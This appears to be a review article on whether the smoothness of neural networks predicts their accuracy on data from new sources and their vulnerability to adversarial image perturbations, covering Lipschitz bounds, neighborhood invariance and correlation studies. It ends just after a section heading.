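# Model smoothness as a predictor of out-of-domain generalisation and adversarial vulnerability in neural networks

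## What smoothness means and what it is asked to predict

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers call a network smooth when small changes to its input change its output little. Engineers can often measure smoothness on a trained network without knowing the right answers, so it would be a convenient warning sign if it also predicted failure. The two kinds of failure considered here are a drop in accuracy on data from a new source and errors on inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause them.

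"Smoothness" covers several quantities. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, call it a "broad, vague, catch all term". The two studies most directly concerned with prediction measure different quantities, so a result about one neither confirms nor refutes a result about the other. Ng and colleagues measured how consistently a network labels transformed copies of one input, which is called neighborhood invariance. Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, measured the geometry of activity inside the network's hidden layers.

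### Classifiers, labels and accuracy

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For images of handwritten digits, the list runs from 0 to 9. The network first turns the image into a score for each label. A function called softmax then converts the scores S into positive numbers that add up to one:

Pᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

The label with the largest P is the prediction, and that P is the confidence score. The formula does not guarantee that a prediction with a confidence of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being right.

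Test accuracy is the share of examples held back from training that the classifier labels correctly. MNIST, the standard digit dataset, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Computing test accuracy requires the correct label for every test image, and in many applications those labels are expensive. A hospital that wants to check a tumour classifier on its own slides needs a pathologist to read them first.

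Researchers therefore want to forecast accuracy from unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses for such forecasts. An operator could rely on a model where the forecast is good and bring in human judgement where it is poor, or could pick the best of several existing models for an unfamiliar setting. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) also treats these estimates as crucial for real-world use. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), rigorous theory is difficult because neural networks are opaque, and most methods are rules of thumb that draw on the model's own outputs. Neighborhood invariance is one such method.

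### Data from a new source

Out-of-domain data are test data from a different source or distribution than the training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which this difference arises for ordinary practical reasons. It treats each source, or domain, as a probability distribution over inputs and labels, and the training and test data as different mixtures of domains.

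In their image example, which comes from pathology, a classifier predicts whether a patch of lymph node tissue, 96 pixels on a side, contains tumour. A standard network reached 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the hospitals in its training set and 70.3% on patches from a hospital it had never seen. Earlier work on similar data suggests that variation comes mainly from differences in how laboratories stain their slides. Part of the drop might instead occur because the new hospital's patches are harder to classify, which this kind of comparison does not control for. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Networks with the same design and training recipe can therefore differ substantially on new data, and a useful forecast would have to predict those differences.

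The text example uses Amazon product reviews. The classifier predicts a review's star rating, from one to five, and is tested on reviewers who did not appear in the training data. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile was 53.8%. Unlike the hospital figures, these show the spread among new reviewers rather than a drop from familiar reviewers to new ones.

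A frequent cause of such failures is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. In one collection of celebrity portraits, most of the blond people are women. Yu and colleagues report that ordinary classifiers trained on it tend to label blond men as not blond, and with high confidence. Such errors are a problem for any forecast based on smoothness, because a wrong prediction can be as stable as a correct one.

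### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, in the most damaging way available, so that the model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast way of producing them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises for each component of the input. FGSM uses only the direction, and shifts every component that way by the same small amount ε. For one photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can represent, changed the label a large image network gave.

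Goodfellow and colleagues explain how such a small change can have such a large effect using a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, shifting each input by ε in the worst direction changes the score by εmn. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score changes by about 10. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because the increases and decreases it causes cancel out. Stability under random noise is therefore weak evidence of stability under attack.

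Their experiments on digits used a much larger ε of 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent repeats the FGSM step several times, moving the input back inside the permitted range of change whenever a step takes it outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argue that this method is close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients. A network that withstands FGSM may still fail against the iterated version, so a low error rate under FGSM alone can overstate the network's resistance.

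Adversarial vulnerability, the tendency to make such errors, depends on the attack and on ε as well as on the network. Researchers usually report both clean accuracy, measured on unaltered test data, and robust accuracy, measured on the same data under a specified attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 networks whose training included adversarial examples. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against a battery of four attack methods, each of which could shift any pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Its clean accuracy was almost six points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary network.

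### Three families of smoothness measure

The most literal family concerns the rate at which the output changes. A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if, for every pair of inputs,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input. A local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change within a small region around one input. It is usually more informative than a global constant, since most possible inputs are unlike any the network will be given. The input gradient is the slope at a single point. For a network with several outputs, the Jacobian collects the slopes of every output with respect to every input component.

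Computing these quantities normally requires gradients, and so access to the network itself. Exact values are hard to compute for large networks, and Rosca and colleagues note that practitioners often use loose bounds instead. The values also depend on the scale of the network's outputs. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes their slopes ten times larger without changing any label. A small Lipschitz constant can still be useful because, when the top score has a clear lead, it can guarantee that no small change to the input will change the label.

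Label stability is a separate property, tested by transforming an input, for instance by rotating a photograph, and checking whether the model's label stays the same. Yu and colleagues use the term neighborhood invariance for how consistently a model labels altered copies of a test example. If eight of ten copies of a photograph get the same label, the invariance is 0.8 when measured as a simple proportion.

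Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, added confidence to the count. Their effective invariance compares an image with one transformed copy. It is zero if the two labels differ. If they agree, it equals

√(p · pₜ)

where p and pₜ are the confidence scores on the original and on the copy. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 on the same label give 0.6. Deng and colleagues then average over all test images. Their reason for the weighting is that a classifier which hesitates on both images, and happens to choose the same label twice, has not shown much stability.

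Measures of label stability require only the network's outputs, not gradients or correct answers. The simple count uses predicted labels, and effective invariance also uses confidence scores. However, someone has to choose the transformations. Deng and colleagues used rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees and the removal of colour. A transformation counts as small here if it barely changes the meaning of the image, even if it is very large by the distance in the Lipschitz formula. A quarter turn, for example, leaves the subject of a photograph unchanged but alters almost every pixel.

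Jiang and colleagues studied spectral decay, which is measured from the activity of a hidden layer, meaning a layer between the network's input and output. If the layer has 200 units, its response to each image is a point in a 200-dimensional space, and the responses to a few thousand images form a cloud of points. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is widest, then the widest direction at right angles to it, and so on. The variances along these directions, in descending order, are the layer's eigenspectrum.

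In many cases the n-th variance falls roughly as n to the power −α, where α is the spectral exponent. A larger α means faster decay: the first four variances are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 when α = 1, and to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 when α = 2. Jiang and colleagues estimated α from the ten largest variances and interpreted a larger value as a smoother representation. They relied on the view, from research on the visual cortex of mice, that slow decay leaves room for fine and irrelevant detail. Measuring α requires a record of internal activity, which users of closed commercial models do not have. The approach is still in use. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) links the weak robustness of conventionally trained networks to slower decay in part of the spectrum.

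| Family | What it measures | What it requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change | How fast the output can move as the input moves | Gradients | Input gradient, local Lipschitz constant |
| Label stability | How often the label survives a transformation | Outputs only | Neighborhood invariance, effective invariance |
| Spectral decay | How quickly the variances of a hidden layer fall | Internal activity | Spectral exponent |

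The families of measures can disagree. If the final layer of a network outputs "cat" for every input, label stability is perfect and the rate of change is zero, whatever the eigenspectra of the hidden layers look like. No smoothness measure is sufficient alone because, as Rosca and colleagues note, a constant function is very smooth but not very useful.

### Smoothness in the input and flatness in the weights

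The words "smooth", "flat" and "sharp" also appear in a large literature on how a network's loss changes when its weights move and the input stays fixed. A network has reached a flat minimum if its loss stays low when the weights shift a little, and a sharp one if the loss rises steeply. Many researchers have associated flat minima with good accuracy on new data, but that work is not direct evidence about input smoothness.

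There is a real connection, which Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, trace to the first layer. That layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁. A nudge to the input and a nudge to the first-layer weights therefore reach the rest of the network through the same product, W₁x. For a network with a single output f, it follows that

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W₁ f‖

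If the gradient of a network's output with respect to its first-layer weights W₁ is small, the gradient with respect to its input x cannot be large, provided W₁ is not too large and x is not too close to zero. For a network that fits its training data exactly under squared loss, Ma and Ying's flatness measure equals the average squared gradient with respect to all the weights, so lower values mean a flatter minimum. A flat minimum therefore limits the input gradient at the training points. In Ma and Ying's experiments on two image datasets, the weight and input gradients increased and decreased together.

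Flatness is nevertheless a poor substitute for input smoothness. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, doubling the weights into a hidden layer and halving the weights out of it does not change the function the network computes (ignoring any constant offsets). The labels and input gradients therefore stay the same, but the flatness changes. *The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) gives this as a reason for measuring sharpness in the input instead.

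Smoothness in the input can conflict with smoothness in the weights, so a finding about flat minima shows little about input smoothness. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) studied training on adversarial examples in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*. Their analysis implies that flattening the loss with respect to the input tends to make it less smooth with respect to the weights. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that sharper minima often came with better accuracy on new data and better robustness, although the pattern differed between experimental conditions.

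### How researchers score a prediction

To find out whether a smoothness measure predicts accuracy, researchers take a pool of trained classifiers, compute the measure for each, and compare the results with the true accuracies. Two statistics are common, and both run from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares only the order of the models:

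ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's rank by smoothness and its rank by accuracy. Two invented pools of five models show how far apart r and ρ can be.

| Model | Smoothness, pool 1 | Accuracy, pool 1 | Smoothness, pool 2 | Accuracy, pool 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 52% | 0.30 | 30% |
| B | 0.60 | 61% | 0.80 | 73% |
| C | 0.70 | 58% | 0.81 | 72% |
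| D | 0.80 | 70% | 0.82 | 71% |
| E | 0.90 | 74% | 0.83 | 70% |

In pool 1, only B and C are out of order, by one place each. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. The value of r is 0.94. In pool 2, r rises to 0.99 but ρ is 0. Model A is very bad and determines the fitted line almost by itself. Among the other four, which are the only models anyone would consider using, the smoothest is the least accurate.

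This happens with real models too. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a few outliers raise R², the share of variation that a straight line explains, to 0.912, although ρ is only 0.475. In another, R² is 0.881 and ρ is −0.911. The line fits well but slopes the wrong way, and R² doesn't show this because it has no sign. They therefore prefer ρ, and count a method as effective on a dataset when ρ exceeds 0.7. Deng and colleagues report both r and ρ, after stretching the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point difference means more.

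A measure with a high ρ can be used to pick out the better models but not to tell how accurate any of them is, so all five could be unfit for use. The correlation also depends on what is being compared. Deng and colleagues compare many models on one dataset and, separately, one model across many datasets, and success at the first does not ensure success at the second. Yu and colleagues observe that some earlier studies computed correlations only among models of the same architecture, where most values were above 0.95. Their own benchmark mixes architectures, which makes the test harder and closer to the choice a user faces.

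## Theory: when smoothness should help and when it cannot

The theoretical case for smoothness begins with a short calculation. Suppose that, at a given input, a classifier's top score exceeds every other score by at least m. Suppose also that each of these gaps changes at a rate of at most L anywhere nearby. If someone moves the input by a distance r, a gap that started at m or more is still at least

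m − L · r

This is positive whenever r is less than m/L, so no change smaller than m/L can alter the label. For example, if m = 2 and L = 10, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the label, even one chosen by an attacker.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a version of the guarantee in which L has to hold only within some distance R of the input. The guarantee then extends to m/L or R, whichever is smaller. The local version is much more useful because a good classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between classes, and a global constant reflects only the sharp parts. In their experiments, local estimates of L were up to eight times smaller than global ones. For linear scores, the exact distance at which the label changes is the smallest ratio of a score gap to its rate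 of change. For nonlinear networks, the true distance can be much larger than m/L.

The guarantee depends on how one measures distance. A Euclidean distance of 0.2 allows a single pixel to change by 0.2, but if all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit change equally, each can change by only 0.2/√784, or about 0.007. The guarantee also depends on whether L limits changes in the gaps between scores or in the whole list of scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the second case. The top score can then fall while another rises, and the safe Euclidean distance shrinks by a factor of √2, from 0.2 to about 0.14.

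A valid L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a quick upper bound, but usually a very loose one. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, which would reduce the safe distance for m = 2 to about 0.002. Attention layers, a core component of language models, have no finite global constant, as Brau and colleagues point out. The input gradient is much easier to compute, but dividing m by it can overstate the safe distance, because the slope may be steeper a short distance away. The resulting estimate may still rank networks correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that a network is safe within that distance.

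### Why a small L predicts little without m

The guarantee depends on a ratio, so L alone does not determine it. Three invented networks show the difficulty.

| Network | Smallest gap, m | Rate of change, L | Safe distance, m/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Network B is ten times smoother than A, but its safe distance is a quarter of A's. Network C could be A with every score divided by ten.

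Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L produces a 1-Lipschitz network with the same labels, accuracy and resistance to attack. A ranking of classifiers by L may therefore reflect nothing more than the scale of their scores. The gap m is also uninformative on its own, because an ordinary network can have a large gap at an input and lose it within a very short distance.

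A limit on L doesn't prevent a network from memorising random labels either. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones, and it reached 99.96% accuracy on those labels. No classifier can predict random labels for new images better than chance, so the network was smooth and fit its training data but could not generalise. The constraint limits the slope of the scores, but the boundary between classes can still take almost any shape.

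Smoothness and accuracy are compatible in principle if the classes are well separated. Suppose every example of one class is at least a distance c from every example of the other. A classifier's score can then equal +1 on the first class and −1 on the second while changing at a rate of no more than 2/c. The score has to change by 1 before the label changes, so every example is safe up to a distance of c/2. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives this construction and argues that the training methods of the time fell far short of it. Their guarantees were about as weak on training data as on validation data, which suggests that the networks were underfitting rather than overfitting.

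### Accuracy close to the training data

Similar reasoning, starting from a training example, links smoothness to accuracy. Ma and Ying consider a network f that fits its training data exactly, so it equals the correct function f* at every training input. Between a training input and a test input at most δ away, f changes by at most Gδ and f* by at most Hδ, where G and H are the steepest slopes of f and f* nearby. The error at the test input is therefore at most (G + H)δ.

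Some test inputs will be farther than δ from every training input. If they make up a share q of the total, and neither function ever exceeds M in size, the average squared error is at most

2(G² + H²)δ² + 4M²q

This is a simplified form of Ma and Ying's bound. They replace G with quantities from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the training process that adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. SGD cannot settle at a solution where the slopes with respect to the weights are too large, because its noisy steps would move it away. In the simplest case, the average squared slope with respect to any one weight is at most 2/η, where η is the step size. The earlier first-layer argument then turns limits on the weight slopes into limits on the input slopes. Larger steps and, in the more general versions, smaller batches give tighter limits.

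The argument depends heavily on the assumption that most test inputs lie close to training inputs. This is reasonable if the data occupy a surface with few dimensions, as Ma and Ying suppose. It becomes harder to satisfy as the number of dimensions grows, because halving the typical distance to the nearest example on a d-dimensional surface takes roughly 2ᵈ times as many examples, or about a thousand times as many for d = 10. Ma and Ying also derive a bound for adversarial changes, but it too covers only inputs near the training examples. It limits how much the output changes, so whether the label stays the same still depends on the gap m.

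Béthune and colleagues prove that the average loss of 1-Lipschitz networks on the training data converges to their average loss on new data as the training set grows. If the classifier must keep a margin between the classes, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the network. This is consistent with the random-label result, because the guarantee describes large training sets and classifiers with a margin, while memorising arbitrary labels is possible when the set is finite and the margin can be tiny. These guarantees, like Ma and Ying's, concern new data from the same distribution as the training data.

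### What remains on a new source

An example with invented numbers shows how Ma and Ying's bound depends on the source of the test data. Let G = 2, H = 1, M = 1 and δ = 0.1, and suppose that 2% of test inputs are far from the training data. The first term is 0.10 and the second 0.08, for a total of 0.18. If 90% of inputs at a new hospital are far from the training data, the second term rises to 3.60 and the total to 3.70, close to the bound of 4 that holds for any two functions of this size. Halving G would lower the total only to 3.64. The network may still do well on the distant inputs, but neither the bound nor the network's smoothness near the training data gives any information about them.

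Another group of bounds takes account of how far the data have moved. The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which one must shift the points of the first to turn it into the second. If a model's error changes at a rate of at most L as the data point moves, its average errors on the two sources differ by at most L · W, an inequality that *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) uses to bound error on a new source. *Learning where to learn* (2025) separates the contribution of the model from that of the problem:

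difference in average error ≤ (L of the model + L of the correct function) · W

The upper bound on this difference is smaller for a smoother model, so the theory does favour smoothness out of domain. In image space, however, the bound is often too large to be useful. A pathology patch of 96 by 96 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 27,648 numbers. If a new stain raised each of them by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, W would be 0.1 × √27,648, or about 16.6. Even with a combined L of only 0.1, the bound would allow the average error to rise by 1.66. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound would allow any error rate, although a classifier that ignored overall brightness would lose no accuracy.

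This mismatch is one reason to test whether a model's predicted label stays the same when an image is recoloured or rotated, since that test treats such changes as small. The theorems above are stated in terms of distance in the input space, so they don't directly support neighborhood invariance or effective invariance as predictors. They also don't involve the spectral exponent of a hidden layer.

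*On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (2025) takes a version of the bound with a further term, λ, from earlier work on adapting models to new domains. In this version, error on the new source is at most the error on the old one, plus a term that grows with L · W, plus λ. The term λ is the lowest combined error that any single model in the family achieves on the two sources, so it is large when no model does well on both. Calculating λ requires labels from the new source, which a forecast should not need.

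### Why some smoothness assumption is necessary

One might hope to avoid assumptions about the input by studying the training run in detail. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove that this cannot work in general. They start from any network F, with weights w and input z, and build a second one:

F̃(w, z) = F(w, z) + ψ(z) · φ(w)

The function ψ is zero, with zero slope, at every training input, but nonzero at one chosen held-out input. The function φ depends only on the weights and has different values at the start and end of training. The extra term and its derivative with respect to the weights are zero at every training input, so both networks take the same training steps and have the same outputs, gradients and losses on the training data throughout. At the held-out input, their outputs change by different amounts. If ψ equals 1 there and φ rises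 by 3 during training, the two changes differ by 3.

Both networks are infinitely differentiable, so smoothness in the sense of having no jumps or corners does not exclude the problem. A numerical limit on the slope is more useful. ψ has to rise from 0 at the nearest training input to 1 at the held-out one. If the two inputs are 0.1 apart, its slope must reach at least 10 somewhere, which a limit could rule out, but if they are 10 apart, a slope of 0.1 is enough. A limit on slope therefore constrains a network's behaviour much more near its training data than far from it, which agrees with Ma and Ying's bound.

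Because ψ has zero slope at the training inputs, the two networks also have identical input gradients there, so no smoothness measure based only on those gradients could distinguish them. A measure calculated on or around the new inputs, such as neighborhood invariance, might distinguish them. However, the second network is artificial, and the theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary training tends to produce anything like it.

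Litman and Guo also calculate how much stronger assumptions achieve. Suppose that the data lie on a d-dimensional surface and that the network has s well-behaved derivatives with respect to its input, where s is greater than d/2. The part of the change in test outputs that the change in training outputs leaves undetermined is then at most proportional to

h^(s − d/2)

where h is the largest distance from any point on the surface to its nearest training input. With n evenly spread examples, h shrinks like n^(−1/d), so the whole bound shrinks like n^(−(s/d − 1/2)). For d = 2 and s = 4, a hundred times as much data reduces it a thousandfold, if everything else stays fixed. For d = 20 and s = 11, the same increase in data reduces it by only about a fifth. Litman and Guo accordingly describe the result as most informative for data with few underlying dimensions.

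### The constant classifier

Prediction beyond the training data requires some smoothness, but a model that is as smooth as possible gives the same output for every input and does no better than guessing. A network that labels every input "cat", for example, is right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes.

A classifier that gives every image the same output is perfectly smooth, and it passes one version of the out-of-domain test. If it always answers "healthy" on patches split evenly between tumour and healthy tissue, it scores 50% at both the training hospitals and a new one, so its accuracy does not drop. Smoothness can therefore be associated with a small drop in accuracy without being associated with high accuracy, which is what anyone choosing a model for a new hospital needs.

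The problem extends to less obvious cases even if a researcher excludes the constant classifier by hand. Béthune and colleagues define a robustness score that penalises mistakes. For two classes and a 1-Lipschitz network, the predicted label cannot change within a distance equal to the size of the output. They count that distance as positive if the label is correct and negative if it is wrong, then average within each class. For one class alone, the constant classifier that always predicts that class has the highest possible score. For both classes together, the highest possible total is the Wasserstein distance between them. Yet for some pairs of classes that do not overlap, every classifier that achieves this total is wrong nearly half the time. The average can be high despite many mistakes if other points are correctly classified and far from the boundary.

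The same tension appears in error bounds. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) bounds how much worse a trained classifier does on the target data than the best possible classifier. The bound is roughly the square root of the sum of three terms: the misfit of the best network in the permitted family, a term for the finite amount of training data, and L · W. Lowering L shrinks the third term but also narrows the family, which raises the first. The bound may therefore be lowest at an intermediate L. This is consistent with the observation that any classifier can be rescaled to L = 1, because rescaling changes the predicted probabilities, on which the misfit depends.

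Comparing smoothness is most meaningful among networks that fit their training data about equally well. If the comparison includes badly undertrained networks with nearly constant outputs, the smoothest networks could be the least accurate.

### Random noise and deliberate attack

Random noise does far less harm than an attack of the same size because its effects largely cancel out, as in the linear example of Goodfellow and colleagues. If the score is the sum of 784 pixel values, each multiplied by the same weight w, FGSM moves the score by 784wε. Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε at each pixel moves it with a standard deviation of √784 · wε, or 28wε. The attack therefore shifts the score 28 times as much as noise typically does, although both changes have about the same Euclidean length.

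With w = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the attack moves the score by 0.784 and the noise typically moves it by 0.028. If the score is 0.5 from the decision boundary, the attack succeeds, whereas noise would need a shift of almost 18 standard deviations to cross it. The ratio of the two shifts is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with resolution. It is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

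Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turn this into a set of theorems. The simplest concerns an input at distance ε from a flat decision boundary in n dimensions. If one picks a random change of length up to δ, with δ at least ε, the chance that it crosses the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

In their fuller model, the examples of each class lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. The centres of the two balls are 2ε apart, so they overlap heavily, and the classifier divides the space halfway between them. Take ε = 0.05, n = 10,000 and examples spread uniformly through each ball. The theorems then give three results:

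- The classifier labels more than 99.999% of examples correctly.
- For more than 99.999% of examples, a change of length 0.1 in the right direction produces an error.
- A random change of length up to 0.1 produces an error in fewer than 1 in 30,000 cases.

These results are compatible because of the geometry of high-dimensional balls. Along any single direction, nearly all the points of such a ball lie close to its centre, with a typical spread of about 1/√n, which is 0.01 here. Most examples are therefore about 0.05 from the boundary, five times the spread, which is enough for almost perfect accuracy. An attacker only needs to move an example that 0.05 to reach the boundary, but a random change of length 0.1 is spread over 10,000 directions and moves the example towards or away from the boundary by only about 0.001.

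The classifier in this model can use the position along the line between the two centres as its score. This score changes at a rate of exactly 1, so the classifier is not steep. Sutton and colleagues use this to correct an early explanation of adversarial examples, which attributed them to large Jacobians and Lipschitz constants. Those can cause vulnerability, but a small gap is enough by itself. The ratio m/L still equals the distance to the boundary here, since a score of 0.05 divided by a rate of 1 is 0.05.

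Their experiments show the same pattern in trained networks. They trained separate networks to distinguish pairs of classes and searched for a small gradient-based attack on each image. On CIFAR-10 the median test accuracy was 95.80%, and the attack succeeded on 89.96% of test images. For each vulnerable image they tried 2,000 random changes at each of several sizes. The table gives the share of vulnerable test images for which at least one of the 2,000 changes caused an error. It also gives the theoretical limit for one random change and a flat boundary in 784 dimensions, which is the number of pixels in each of Fashion MNIST's greyscale pictures of clothing.

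| Maximum random change, relative to the attack | Theoretical limit for one try | Fashion MNIST, 2,000 tries | CIFAR-10, 2,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.09% | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 13.35% | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 0.01 | 57.43% | 40.57% |

Random changes twice as large as the attack almost never worked. At five times the size of the attack, the flat-boundary formula would allow 2,000 random tries to succeed on only about 0.01% of Fashion MNIST images, but they succeeded on 13.35%. Real boundaries are curved, and the attack may have overestimated the distance to the nearest one. The contrast between the attack and random changes was greater for a standard network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack succeeded on 94.2% of images, while random changes ten times as large altered the label of only 2.5% of the vulnerable ones.

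There is an exception when the classes touch. Sutton and colleagues analyse two half-balls that meet along their flat faces. The chance that random noise changes the label then stays above a fixed positive value however many dimensions there are. With any fixed gap between the classes, that chance falls to zero as the number of dimensions increases, so a modest gap is enough to prevent random testing from revealing vulnerability.

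Noise can still form part of a real defence. Randomized smoothing, which Brau and colleagues describe, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, has the network classify each copy, and takes the majority label. With a chosen level of confidence, no change to the input within a certain distance will alter that label, and the distance grows with the size of the majority. This guarantee applies to the voting procedure, which is a new classifier, and not to the original network.

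### Limits that apply to every classifier

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) ask how robust any classifier could be. They assume that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random Gaussian numbers into an image. They also assume that the generator is smooth, so that moving the list by a distance t moves the image by at most Kt, for some constant K. This smoothness is a property of the data, and they assume nothing about the smoothness of the classifier.

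If no class accounts for more than half of the images, the share of images whose label a change of size η can alter is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/K)²/2)

For η = 2K this comes to 83%. The figure is high because Gaussian points in many dimensions cluster near any boundary that divides them into large portions. If a region contains half the points, extending it by a distance of 2 in every direction takes in at least 97.7% of them. The relative size of the change depends on d. If images are scaled to have the same average length as the lists of random numbers, about √d, then for K = 1 a change of 2 is 20% of that length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000.

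The condition on class sizes excludes the constant classifier, which no change to an image can fool because it puts every image in one class. Among classifiers that divide the images, the most robust have boundaries that are flat in the space of the generator's random inputs, though these boundaries can look highly irregular in pixel space. The limit becomes stricter as the number of classes grows.

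Fawzi and colleagues compared the limit with real networks by training a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10. According to the limit, changes of 10% of the average image length can fool any classifier on at least a quarter of images. An ordinary network of the time reached that failure rate with changes of 0.02%, which is 500 times smaller, and an adversarially trained one with changes of 0.2%, which is 50 times smaller. The limit therefore explains little of their vulnerability, and it does not rule out that smoother or better-trained networks could be much more robust.

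These results are compatible with the earlier construction, which is safe up to c/2 for classes a distance c apart, because the two rest on different assumptions. A continuous generator fills the space between its images, so any two classes meet somewhere and no gap c exists. If the real classes are separate, a single smooth generator describes them badly, and the limit weakens or disappears. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision does withstand small changes of this kind, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

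## Correlations across many trained classifiers

The evidence on label stability comes from measurements on large pools of trained classifiers. The theorems above don't cover label stability, and they describe what a network could do rather than what trained networks usually do.

### Neighborhood invariance

Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest studies of this kind, *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*. An earlier version had "local manifold smoothness" in its title instead. Their measure takes four steps:

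1. Take an input from the new source, without its correct label.
2. Make several transformed copies of it, for example by cropping or recolouring a photograph.
3. Classify every copy and find the most common label. The input's score is the share of copies with that label.
4. Repeat this for every test input and average the scores.

With N test inputs and K copies of each, the result is

NI = (1/N) · Σᵢ max_c nᵢ(c) / K

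where nᵢ(c) is the number of copies of input i that the classifier labels c.

Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten copies of a photograph "dog" and two "wolf". If all ten copies of a second photograph get the same label, and the copies of a third split five, three and two, the photographs score 0.8, 1.0 and 0.5, an average of 0.77. The first photograph would still score 0.8 even if it showed a wolf. The lowest possible score for ten copies is 0.5 if there are two labels and 0.1 if there are ten, so scores are comparable only between classifiers that do the same task.

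The study covers more than 4,600 models and more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. The tasks are image classification, sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable) and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Ng and colleagues report a strong correlation between neighborhood invariance and out-of-domain accuracy. This account is based on the study's abstract and later work describing the measure, so it gives no correlations for individual datasets.

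*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as evidence that the measure still works out of domain where other methods fail. It is a position paper and adds no new test, but it offers an explanation for the link. A model that ignores a set of transformations can treat an input and all its transformed copies as a single case, so it has a simpler problem to learn.

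Choosing suitable transformations can be difficult, though Lee and colleagues also count it as an advantage that the measure requires nothing else. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, so a classifier that still labels it a 6 is wrong. In natural language inference, deleting the word "not" can reverse the right answer. When Yu and colleagues re-ran the measure for their benchmark, they left out both text datasets because they saw no straightforward way to make the transformed copies.

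### Effective invariance

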